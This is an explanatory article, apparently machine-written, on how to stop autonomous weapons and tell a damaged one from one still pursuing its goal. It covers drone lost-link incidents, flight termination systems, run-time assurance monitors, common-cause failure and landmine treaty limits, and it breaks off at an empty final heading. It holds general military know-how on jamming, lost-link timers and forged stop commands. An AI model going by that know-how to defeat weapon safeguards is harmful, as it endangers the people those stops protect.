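# Disabling an autonomous weapon, and telling whether it is damaged or still pursuing its goal

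## What it means to disable an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The defender is whichever party needs to make the weapon harmless, either the force that fielded it and is entitled to command it (its owner) or the force it threatens. The defender often has to act before knowing why the weapon is still moving. A broken weapon and one that has adapted to damage and is still pursuing its objective can look alike for some time, but they require different responses.

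### A drone that flew on

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone flown by radio from the ground, lost contact with it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, and a manned aircraft went up to bring it down. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a fuller account based on a New York Times report about Pentagon documents disclosed by WikiLeaks. After the crew tried repeatedly to regain control and failed, an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that disabled the Reaper's engine before the drone could cross into Tajikistan. At the last minute, the controller regained the link and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

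The Air Force described the problem as a loss of "positive control", which Harwood explains in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The term describes a symptom, and at the time the Air Force did not know how or why the crew had lost that ability.

Suppose, more generally, that a crew orders an armed drone home and it flies on. At least four explanations fit:

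- The drone is damaged, and a part that it needs in order to turn back no longer works.
- The drone works but never received the recall.
- The drone received the recall, and its software gave priority to some other instruction.
- Someone other than the owner controls it.

Repeating the recall order helps only if the drone didn't receive it the first time. If the software overrode the order, a stronger signal won't help. If an intruder controls the drone, the owner has to regain access or attack its own drone.

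The explanations also overlap. In February 2009, an electrical failure knocked out all communications on an MQ-1B Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, so it could not accept commands because it was damaged (Air Combat Command, *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report*, 2009). An owner may be unable to determine what happened even with some of the wreckage. *Cause of Predator Crash Remains a Mystery*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that another Predator crashed in 2012 shortly after its operators lost the satellite link. The head of the investigation thought a catastrophic loss of power might have come before the crash, but the board could not establish the cause.

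Ordinary programming can cause a weapon to override its operators. A programmer might have the drone discard any order that lacks a valid security code, or refuse changes of route in the last seconds of an attack, and either rule could block a genuine recall. Software can also follow its instructions exactly in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* describes a Reaper that was rolling along a runway in Kuwait after landing in September 2020. Another unit was using the same radio frequency to launch a second drone. The landing aircraft picked up both signals and could no longer receive data from its own ground station. This triggered its lost-link behaviour (what it does when it no longer receives its operator's signals). The drone tried to reach full power and climb away, as would make sense for an aircraft already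 in the air, and it left the runway at a cost of about $42 million.

### Who decides to fire

The Reaper's crew chooses its targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The usual definition, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version defines an operator as a person, so the two mean nearly the same thing. International forums have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

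For anyone who wants to stop a weapon, the useful question is what a person still has to do before it fires.

Under operator-approved engagement, a person selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the machine may do the rest. The Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous and includes many homing missiles among them. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes another example, the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine. Once a human has picked the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. A person can prevent the attack by withholding approval, but may not be able to call it off even seconds after approving it.

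In an operator-supervised engagement, the weapon selects targets and fires without human approval, while a person watches and can intervene. The Pentagon counts this as a form of autonomous weapon and expects the operator to be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This works only if the order to halt arrives in time. In an unsupervised engagement, no one can send that order, so any means of stopping the weapon must be built in before it is deployed.

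People often label the three arrangements "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". These labels are handy but unofficial. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The labels also describe a mode of operation better than a machine, since one weapon may have several modes.

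### Where a stop can act

A stop is any command or built-in mechanism that ends the machine's ability to use force, whether or not the machine keeps moving. A recall is not a stop, because a drone flying home with live missiles can still fire them.

An autonomous weapon works in four stages: sensing, planning, control and actuation. In the sensing stage, cameras, radar, satellite navigation and gyroscopes measure the surroundings and the machine's position and motion. Planning turns those measurements into a decision, such as which object to attack or which route to fly. Control turns the decision into small, rapid corrections, such as a few degrees of rudder or slightly more power to one motor, and compares the result with the plan. Actuation is the physical stage, in which motors turn, fins move, and a mechanism releases the weapon or arms its fuze.

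The radio link feeds into this chain from outside. Its uplink carries orders to the machine and its return link carries data back, and either can fail without the other. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* says that a Predator lost its return link in May 2009, failed to come back to base and presumably crashed, though nobody found a crash site. If only the uplink worked, an owner could send a stop command but would have no way of learning whether it had taken effect.

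Cutting the communications link will by itself stop an autonomous weapon only if the weapon needs the link to attack. In 2026, OpenAI argued that keeping its models in data centres would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon that must make decisions in real time has to carry its model on board. Anthropic rejected that premise, according to press reports collected by Transformer, arguing that drones can use both on-board and remote computing. Drones like those already flying in Ukraine often use a small on-board computer to make the split-second judgement about whether something is a target, and remote computers for the rest. Jamming such a drone early may deprive it of a target, but jamming it after the on-board computer has locked on may accomplish nothing.

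Blocking the sensors is also uncertain, because a machine can continue for a while on its last estimate of its own position and the target's. A stop in the planning stage, such as a rule that cancels the attack outside a set area, works as long as the software and the position estimate are sound. A cut-off at the actuators depends on less, because a separate circuit can lock the weapon release regardless of what the planner computes. The Predator that lost all communications in February 2009 had a mechanism of roughly this type. Without any order from the ground, a pre-programmed routine shut down the engine and put the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin. It hit nobody, but the method is crude because the drone comes down wherever it happens to be.

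### Four meanings of "disabled"

Soldiers and engineers use "disabled" to mean that a machine cannot fire, cannot move, cannot complete its mission, or has been destroyed. Much confusion arises when people prove that one of these is true and assume that another is too.

Army analysts faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. Early computer models used the point of impact on a tank to calculate a single probability of a "kill", with no indication of what had broken. Deitz and Bray (2017), in *An Integrating Framework for Interdisciplinary Military Analyses*, recount how modellers preparing for live-fire tests of the Abrams tank split the calculation into three steps. They worked out which components the hit would damage, then what the vehicle could still do, and then how well it could still perform its task. The last step depends on the mission as well as the vehicle's condition. Suppose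 damage to one motor cuts a drone's range from 60 kilometres to 25. The drone can no longer reach a target 40 kilometres away, but the damage makes no difference to people at a target 20 kilometres away.

Deitz and Bray complain that analysts routinely reduce the results to a yes or a no. They also point out that component damage accumulates during a mission and that crews make repairs, so analysts have to reassess as conditions change. Calling a weapon "disabled" therefore means that it lacks a particular ability at a particular time.

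A drone with a jammed missile release cannot fire, but it may still have a working camera and be able to send a convoy's position to artillery. A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target, so there is no distinction between moving and firing.

A machine that cannot move can still shoot, as tank crews have done from vehicles with broken tracks. An armed aircraft may also be dangerous to approach after it crashes. In September 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed in Afghanistan after part of its propeller mechanism failed, and friendly ground forces destroyed the wreckage, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2010).

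A mission kill is damage that prevents a machine from completing its task, without necessarily destroying it. Nobody had shot at the Reaper when it headed for Tajikistan, but losing its link had much the same effect, because without a crew to choose targets it could not carry out its mission. It was still armed and flying toward another country's airspace.

Destroying an autonomous weapon is usually the safest way to disable it. But a missile can break up a drone over a town without setting off the drone's warhead, which then falls on the town.

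### What a machine's goal is

For this problem, a machine's goal is just the outcome towards which it keeps correcting its behaviour. The Sidewinder that hit the Reaper was pursuing a goal in this sense, which doesn't imply any wish or awareness.

Many homing missiles steer by a rule that engineers call proportional navigation. The seeker in the nose measures how fast the direction to the target is turning. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile need not turn. If the direction is changing, the missile accelerates sideways by

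a = N × V × ω

where V is the speed at which the gap is closing, ω is the rate at which the line to the target rotates, and N is a constant that the designers choose, typically between 3 and 5. With invented values of N = 4, V = 600 metres per second and ω = 0.01 radians per second, the missile accelerates sideways at 24 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. When the target swerves, ω changes and so does the missile's path. The path varies and the outcome it tends towards stays the same. An artillery shell has no such rule. Once a gust pushes it off line it stays off line, so by this definition it has no goal, however clear the gunner's may be.

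This makes having a goal a different property from being autonomous. A missile that chases an aircraft through every turn has a goal, even if a pilot chose the target. It also separates the machine's goal from what its owner wants. If the Reaper's autopilot was steering back to its course after each gust, then its goal was to hold that course, not to reach Tajikistan. The drone in Kuwait had the goal of taking off, although nobody wanted it to.

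A defender can apply this definition by watching how the weapon moves. A missile with a jammed fin that still steers toward its target with its remaining fins is pursuing its goal despite the damage. A missile that tumbles is not, at least while it tumbles. An observer can learn very little from a single straight stretch of flight, because a machine holding its course and a machine that can no longer turn both fly straight.

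### What each defender can see

An owner starts with large advantages. It receives telemetry, the measurements that the machine sends about its engine, position, battery and weapons. It holds the command keys, the secret codes that a well-designed machine requires before it accepts an order. It also knows, or can look up, the machine's lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact.

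The first two advantages depend on the radio. A Predator disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East and Central Asia region, after its satellite link failed and the crew could not restore it. The Air Force gave the reason as unknown and still had not located the aircraft in January 2019, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019). Without the link, an owner has only the last data it received and its knowledge of the program. That knowledge is still useful, because an owner who has read the lost-link procedure can predict a turn for home that an outsider would have to guess at.

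The opposing force can observe the weapon only from outside, through radar, cameras and radio receivers, which may not show whether it has been disabled. On 9 April 2026 an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, an MQ-4C Triton, vanished from public flight-tracking sites near the Strait of Hormuz. People following the track saw it end, but a crash, an attack or a transponder that had stopped transmitting could each have explained that. Anews' *US confirms loss of $238M surveillance drone during Iran war* (2026) reported that the Navy later confirmed the loss but withheld the location and gave no cause.

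The other aircraft, a NATO RQ-4D, broadcast 7600, the standard code for lost communications, during a November flight over the Black Sea. It then appeared to abandon its mission and turn for base on autopilot, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's report *UAV RQ-4D hơn 220 triệu USD của NATO mất kết nối*. On another occasion, an RQ-4D lost its link and kept patrolling the same stretch of sea, according to Профиль's *Разведывательный беспилотник НАТО потерял связь над Чёрным морем*. That report relies on an unnamed source of the Russian news agency TASS, so it deserves some caution. If the report is right, the two drones signalled the same fault but then acted differently, and outside observers could not tell whether the second was following its program or was back under its crew's control.

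An outside observer may not even be able to tell whose machine it is. BGR's *This US Navy Base Shot Down An Unauthorized Drone* reports that in February, guards at a US naval air station near Seattle disabled a small quadcopter as soon as they spotted it. They learned only afterwards that it carried no explosives and that a Navy reservist had been flying it on his break.

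## Designing a stop that works when the radio link does not

The designer of a weapon has to decide who may order it to stop, how it will check the order, which hardware will carry it out, and what state the weapon should end up in. All of this is harder when the radio link fails, because the weapon can then act only on instructions its owner gave earlier.

### Who may give the order

American test ranges publish detailed rules for ending a flight, because a missile or target drone that goes astray could hit a town. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) shows what engineers demand when a failed stop could kill bystanders, though it does not govern weapons in combat. Under the standard, the range's safety staff control the equipment that ends the flight, and the team testing the vehicle may not activate it without their approval. This is sensible,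 since people running a test have a reason to let a doubtful flight continue longer.

An owner could divide authority over a weapon in the same way, so that the stop does not depend on a crew's judgement of its own attack. But each extra person who holds a stop key gives an enemy another person to steal it from.

Some engagements are too fast for anyone to give an order or too long for anyone to keep watching. For these cases, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a solution modelled on advance care directives, in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would first study the weapon in simulation, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones speeded up, and then authorise particular future actions in an "advance control directive". Devitt does not say what limits a directive should contain. An end date seems essential,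 because if the link failed under an open-ended directive, nobody could deactivate the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt cites, wants people to be able to deactivate these weapons in time.

### Checking that the order is genuine

Range receivers guard against accidents by requiring two commands in the right order. In one common design, the receiver detects four radio tones. Tones A and C together arm the system, and A and B together then end the flight. Stray interference is unlikely to produce both pairs in sequence, but anyone who knows the tones could send them.

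Signal strength gives some further protection. US rules for space launches, in a copy CustomsMobile checked in February 2026, require that under normal conditions the signal be 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power. They also forbid any time gap between transmitters long enough for an unauthorised one to capture the receiver.

In a war, the enemy may have the stronger transmitter, so a weapon needs a cryptographic check on the orders it receives. The owner's transmitter computes a short code from the order, a running number and a secret key. The weapon repeats the calculation and compares the results. An enemy without the key cannot produce a valid code, and the running number prevents the enemy from reusing a recording of an old order.

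The same check will also reject the owner if someone loaded the wrong key. A designer can reduce this risk by making it easier to stop the weapon than to restart it, since the owner would lose one weapon to a forged stop, but a forged restart could kill people. The stop command still needs some protection, because nobody will field a weapon that any enemy with a radio can switch off.

### Separate hardware for ending the flight

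A flight termination system is equipment used only to end a vehicle's flight. It has its own power source, and the Range Commanders Council's standard requires that no failure elsewhere in the vehicle prevent it from working. The termination signal goes directly from the system's receiver to the devices that end the flight, bypassing the flight computer.

For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the standard accepts one independent termination path, with the ordinary control link as a backup. The independent path takes priority, and the ordinary link cannot override it. Termination must leave the aircraft unable to glide. The system may do this by moving the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls out of controlled flight. Termination must also be irreversible once it begins, which protects against a faulty flight computer pulling the aircraft out of the fall and flying on.

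*System Considerations*, a reposted extract from a US Navy manual, is less strict. It says only that an independent system "may be required" if an unmanned aircraft has no other redundancy.

NASA (2023) describes flight termination as "fail-destruct" rather than fail-safe. Commercial designers of uncrewed rockets built these systems mainly to fire when needed, with weaker protection against firing by accident. When a crew is aboard, NASA wants the system to withstand any two faults without firing. A weapon designer faces the same trade-off, because each safeguard against an accidental stop adds a part that can block an intended one.

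A flight termination system that relies on radio fails if nobody notices that the vehicle has gone wrong or if the receiver doesn't pick up the order. Range operators also plan for the wreckage to fall inside an area they can evacuate, and no such area exists beneath a drone over a city at war.

An autonomous flight termination system closes the first two gaps. An on-board computer ends the flight if the vehicle breaks preset limits, behaves erratically or starts to break up. The computer must have at least two independent sources of position data, and none should drop out for more than three seconds. The standard suggests adding a separate circuit that ends the flight if the computer itself stops working normally. The Range Commanders Council lets this system replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The system also cannot detect that a weapon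 is attacking the wrong building if the weapon is flying normally and within its limits.

### What the weapon does after it stops

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when it fails or is stopped, and no single state is safe everywhere.

**Landing** gets a drone out of the air quickly. TacLink C2, a commercial vendor, calls landing on the spot the most conservative response to a lost link because it removes the risk of an uncontrolled flight path. Landing on the spot is dangerous over a motorway or a crowd, and on a battlefield it may also give the enemy an intact weapon, including its software and keys. A fixed-wing aircraft usually needs a runway to land.

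**Loitering** gives the owner time to restore the link. A quadcopter can hover, and an aircraft that cannot hover can circle clear of obstacles. The danger is that an armed machine stays over the same place until its energy runs low. TacLink C2 notes that most hovering drones then descend wherever they are, so loitering may end in a landing anyway.

**Returning** preserves the weapon but brings it back over its owner's people, possibly with a live warhead. Lamprecht, in *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft manual for civilian drone crews, warns that an automatic return may injure people or damage infrastructure because the pilot has no control. An enemy can also follow the drone home. If a false position caused the trouble, the drone may return to the wrong place.

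**Disarming** makes the weapon unable to fire or detonate while the vehicle keeps moving. But a disarmed drone can still crash into someone, and the force it threatens will probably keep shooting at it because they cannot see that it is disarmed. A software fault can also rearm the weapon if the disarming is reversible in software.

**Self-destruction** leaves the least for an enemy to capture. But it is dangerous near the owner's troops, over civilians or while the weapon is still attached to an aircraft, and it can't be undone if ordered by mistake.

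Designers can combine these states. A drone might disarm immediately, circle for ten minutes in case the link returns, and then fly to an empty site and destroy itself. Disarming should come first because it still protects people if a later step fails.

### The problem with silence

Civil aviation already uses sequences of this kind. *UAS Lost Link*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires flight termination if the link cannot be established. According to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a controllers' guide that reposts FAA text, a lost-link procedure should include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and planned termination points.

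Civil regulators want everyone nearby to know what an unmanned aircraft will do when it loses its radio link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* reported that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made flights less predictable for controllers. A later industry standard, DO-400, is meant to make unmanned aircraft of all types behave uniformly, according to a company account quoted by Unmanned Airspace. A weapon's owner has good reason to make its behaviour hard to predict, because an enemy who knows that a drone turns for home after 30 seconds without a signal can switch on a jammer and wait along the route.

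If the weapon stops whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy can stop it with a jammer, but if it keeps going, its owner may have no way to stop it, because enemy jamming, a broken antenna or a mountain can block the order.

The Range Commanders Council's standard allows a test vehicle to carry a fail-safe timer that starts when the receiver loses the expected signal and terminates the flight if the signal does not return in time. Engineers can connect two receivers so that a fault in one does not destroy the vehicle. If one receiver loses the radio signal, the other sends an inhibiting signal that prevents termination, and the flight ends only when both have lost it. This protects against a broken receiver but not against a jammer that blocks both. Range operators accept that they will sometimes destroy a healthy vehicle, but they do not usually face an enemy trying to cause this.

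A longer timer makes it harder for an enemy to stop the weapon by jamming it, but also leaves the owner without control for longer. With a 30-second timer, a hypothetical drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel 900 metres after losing contact, and an enemy could stop it by jamming it for half a minute. With a 10-minute timer, the enemy would have to keep jamming for 10 minutes, and the drone could travel 18 kilometres without control.

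### Limits that need no signal

The designer can ease the dilemma by limiting what the weapon may do while the radio link is down. The simplest limit is on how long it may keep operating. A clock inside the weapon needs no outside signal, so jamming cannot affect it, but a clock that resets to zero after a power cut would restart the time limit.

An area limit protects people outside a set boundary by forbidding attacks there, but it depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals may be able to shift that estimate, which is a good reason to require two independent position sources, as test ranges do.

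Fuel is the hardest limit for faulty software to override, but it is a very loose one. The hypothetical drone above, with two hours of fuel, could end up 216 kilometres away.

A more flexible arrangement gives the weapon authority to fire that expires unless the owner renews it. Suppose the authority lasts 20 minutes, and the owner sends a renewal every five minutes that restarts the 20 minutes. To stop the weapon, the owner stops sending renewals. The enemy cannot jam this stop because it requires no message. To keep the weapon authorized, the enemy would have to forge a renewal, so the cryptographic check now protects against the weapon continuing when it should stop.

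The arrangement also works over a poor link. If each renewal has an even chance of getting through and failures are independent, four in a row will fail one time in 16. A jammer that blocks one message will probably block the next three, so jamming will usually make the authority lapse. The drone can still navigate after that, so the owner may keep the aircraft even though it can no longer attack.

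The drawback is that the weapon may go on attacking for up to 20 minutes after the last renewal, during which the hypothetical drone covers 36 kilometres. A shorter authorisation period reduces this delay but makes the weapon easier to disable by jamming. Expiring authority therefore suits an attack on a remote airfield better than an attack on vehicles near a hospital, where 20 minutes is far too long.

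### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Something on board must enforce time and area limits, and the weapon's main software may be too complicated to trust with the job. With run-time assurance, a simpler mechanism checks the main software's commands and replaces any that would be unsafe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The main controller in this case was a person, but the method works the same way for software.

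In a common version called the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the machine and a simple backup controller can take over from the complex one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to decide when to switch. The monitor works out whether the machine would stay within its limits if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the backup then took over for good. If it would, the complex controller keeps control; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement, with a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

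The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. For a machine that brakes in a straight line, the highest safe speed is

v = √(2 × a × d)

where a is the strongest braking available and d is the distance to the limit. Suppose an invented drone is 300 metres from its boundary and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its highest safe speed is about 42 metres per second. At 40 it may continue for a moment, and at 50 the monitor has already waited too long.

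The designer must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one keeps it until a separate condition is met, such as a reset by a human operator. After stopping a weapon from leaving its permitted area, the monitor should probably stay latched, because whatever sent the weapon toward the boundary may still be present.

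False alarms can defeat the arrangement, because people switch off safety systems that annoy them. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they made the system stand down if a supporting part failed. That is reasonable with a pilot aboard, but an unattended weapon should lose its authority to fire if its monitor fails.

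Run-time assurance has limits of its own:

- **It can enforce only rules that it can check.** Altitude and distance from a boundary are easy to measure. Whether a lorry is carrying soldiers or refugees is not, and a monitor clever enough to judge that would be nearly as hard to verify as the software it watches.
- **Its own faults go uncaught.** *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and backup run correctly. For the same reason, the main software must not be able to alter the monitor, especially if it might resist a stop.
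- **It depends on a model of the machine.** If damage halves the invented drone's braking, its highest safe speed at 300 metres falls to 30 metres per second. A monitor that still uses the healthy figure would let it approach at 40, and it would overshoot the boundary by more than 230 metres.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the requirement to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. The backup can therefore be a neural network, but the checks must still be correct. In one of their case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

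Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller would be enough on its own, because the extra parts add cost, can fail and give attackers more to target.

### Two stops that fail together

A natural response to all these gaps is to fit a second stop. Suppose a weapon has two stop channels, and each fails once in every 100 demands (these are invented figures). If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 demands:

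0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But some causes disable both channels at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. Both may draw on the same battery, run the same faulty software or use the same wrong position. Suppose 10% of each channel's failures come from causes like these. The shared causes disable both channels with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures are independent, with probability 0.009 for each channel, so the total is

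0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

or roughly 1 in 900. The shared causes have made the pair almost eleven times worse, and they account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The pair would also just miss the 0.999 reliability that the Range Commanders Council requires of a termination system, before even considering how many trials it would take to prove the figure.

A third identical channel barely helps if the shared causes would disable it too, because the chance of total failure stays at about 1 in 1,000. With only two channels, cutting the shared portion of failures from 10% to 1% lowers that chance to about 1 in 5,000. Money is therefore much better spent on making the channels different than on adding another copy.

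The test-range standard calls for separate batteries, cables and connectors, and where possible for duplicate components to be mounted well apart and facing different ways, so that one blow or vibration is less likely to break both. Physical separation does not protect against software faults, because two copies of a program will make the same mistake when they receive the same data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such correlated faults are common in components that learn from data, and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. For a weapon, a radio-commanded cut-off and a mechanical timer make a better pair than two radio receivers, because a jammer cannot affect the timer.

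### A numerical standard: landmines

A landmine is far simpler than an armed drone but poses the same problem. Its owner usually has no link to it, so any stop must work without an order. The treaty *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets numerical requirements for such a stop. It came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations' status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 106 parties.

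The treaty distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because a component it needs, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. Anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means must have both features. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a backup, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still function as mines after 120 days.

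For 10,000 activated mines, the limits work out as follows:

| Time after laying | Treaty limit | Mines out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 10% have failed to self-destruct | 1,000 |
| 120 days | At most 1 in 1,000 still function | 10 |

If exactly 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct and none of them explodes later, self-deactivation has to work in at least 990. The backup may therefore fail in at most 1% of the mines whose first mechanism has already failed. A factory test on working mines could miss a defect that affects both mechanisms.

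Self-deactivation, which happens when a mine's battery runs out, is a good backup for self-destruction, which may need electrical power. If the battery dies early, the mine may fail to blow itself up, but if its fuze needs that battery, it can no longer go off as designed either.

The standard sets no limit between the two dates, so all 1,000 leftover mines could still be live just before day 120. The 990 that have deactivated by day 120 still contain explosive, and someone clearing the field cannot tell by looking which ten still work.

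The rules also have exceptions. Anti-personnel mines laid by other means need not meet the figures if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving. Governments could delay compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the treaty took effect. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, says that mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery or missiles must have both mechanisms. The treaty is less strict about anti-vehicle mines. They need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism with a deactivating backup only "to the extent feasible", and no percentages apply to them.

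## Cases in which operators lost control

Armed forces have publicly lost control of their own machines several times since 2007, and these cases show how methods of stopping a machine fail in use. Most of the machines below were not autonomous weapons by the usual definition, and two were built for surveillance. But their owners had to halt a machine that no longer responded to them, as the owner of an autonomous weapon would if they lost control of it.

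### When the lost-link program fails

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that the ground crew lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter's lost-link program should have brought it back to base, but it flew 23 miles roughly north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. According to IEEE Spectrum, the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, and the operators took about 30 minutes to regain control. They did so by switching to another ground control station, so the helicopter could evidently still receive and carry out orders.

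When a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone entered Washington airspace, its automatic return "did not happen as planned," a Navy commander said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that an "unfortunate user action" had contributed. FlightGlobal later reported that the Fire Scout returned to flight on 10 October with updated software and new operating restrictions.

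A lost-link program runs only when the link is down, so even many hours of ordinary flying barely test it. Testers have to cut the link on purpose, preferably over a range where they can still end the flight another way.

An RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound US Army surveillance drone, lost its connection to its ground station during a training flight at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017. Drones that lose their connection typically wait in the air until their operators restore it (Fortune, 2017). The Army searched, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area. Nine days after the loss, a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles away, with a wing missing (CBS News, *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*).

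A Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours. To cover 600 miles in that time, the drone would have to average about 70 miles per hour, so it may well have flown until its fuel ran out. It also had to climb above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges, so its engine and much of its flight control were still working. After the drone was found, a Fort Huachuca spokeswoman quoted in CBS News' *Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado* said that the Army would look into why it had gone to Colorado.

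The Army took its loss of contact with the Shadow as evidence that the drone had crashed. If the drone had been armed, people along its route would therefore have had no warning.

Damage can also disable the lost-link program. On 22 June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in the engine compartment of an MQ-1B Predator. A U.S. Air Force investigation board found that the fire damaged the electrical system, data link and flight controls before the engine failed completely. The aircraft could not fly its emergency lost-link route and crashed. This was a common-cause failure, because one fire disabled both the crew's control and the automatic fallback.

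A working link makes a damaged machine much easier to deal with. Another Fire Scout, returning to the warship USS Simpson, could not lock on to the system it needed for landing at sea, but its operators could still choose where it came down. After several approaches, they moved it a safe distance from the ship and ended the flight in the water, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*.

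### An airship whose stop had no batteries

JLENS was a US Army missile-defence system that used tethered airships to carry radar. On 28 October 2015, one of them was floating about 5,200 feet above Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland when its tether broke. NORAD's *Recovery Operations for JLENS Aerostat* (2015) puts the break at about noon and the landing at about 4 p.m. Fighters tracked the airship as it drifted across Maryland and Pennsylvania. Its trailing tether damaged power lines and cut electricity to 35,000 people.

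The fullest account of the causes is Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016), which draws on people familiar with the investigation and a briefing to congressional staff. The failure developed over 13 hours:

1. A pitot tube, which measured air pressure for the airship, malfunctioned, and the ground crew did not detect or fix the problem.
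2. Without a correct reading, the fans that should have kept up the pressure did not run.
3. The airship lost pressure and turned side-on to the wind.
4. Gusts of up to 69 miles per hour bent its tail fins out of shape.
5. The airship became unstable and pulled on the tether harder than the designers had allowed for.

The airship carried an automatic device that should have deflated it and brought it down within two miles. The airship got its electricity through the tether, so when the tether broke, the device lost its main source of power just when it was needed. It then depended on a backup battery, which nobody had installed. American test ranges avoid this problem by requiring termination equipment to have its own power source, but that rule works only if someone checks that the batteries are in place.

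Other equipment on board did have batteries. The U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017), released in redacted form, describes emergency blowers powered by three battery units, which came on just before the tether broke. The last pictures of the airship show them still running. If these blowers helped keep the airship inflated, as its ordinary fans did, it had emergency power to stay up but not to come down. The airship also sent no transponder signal, because the Federal Aviation Administration had told the JLENS team to turn the transponders off. It stopped only when its mooring lines and tether snagged in a wooded hollow.

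The Army could have anticipated much of the 2015 accident. In March 2002, a US Air Force surveillance airship broke loose in high winds in Texas and drifted more than 300 miles, and the remains of its tether damaged power lines in several counties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerostat accident report released* (2002). Army Times' *After blimp’s wild ride, JLENS program will fly again, NORAD says* reports that investigators blamed the 2015 accident on a combination of design, human error and procedure, and found no single decisive mistake.

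### The gun that killed nine soldiers

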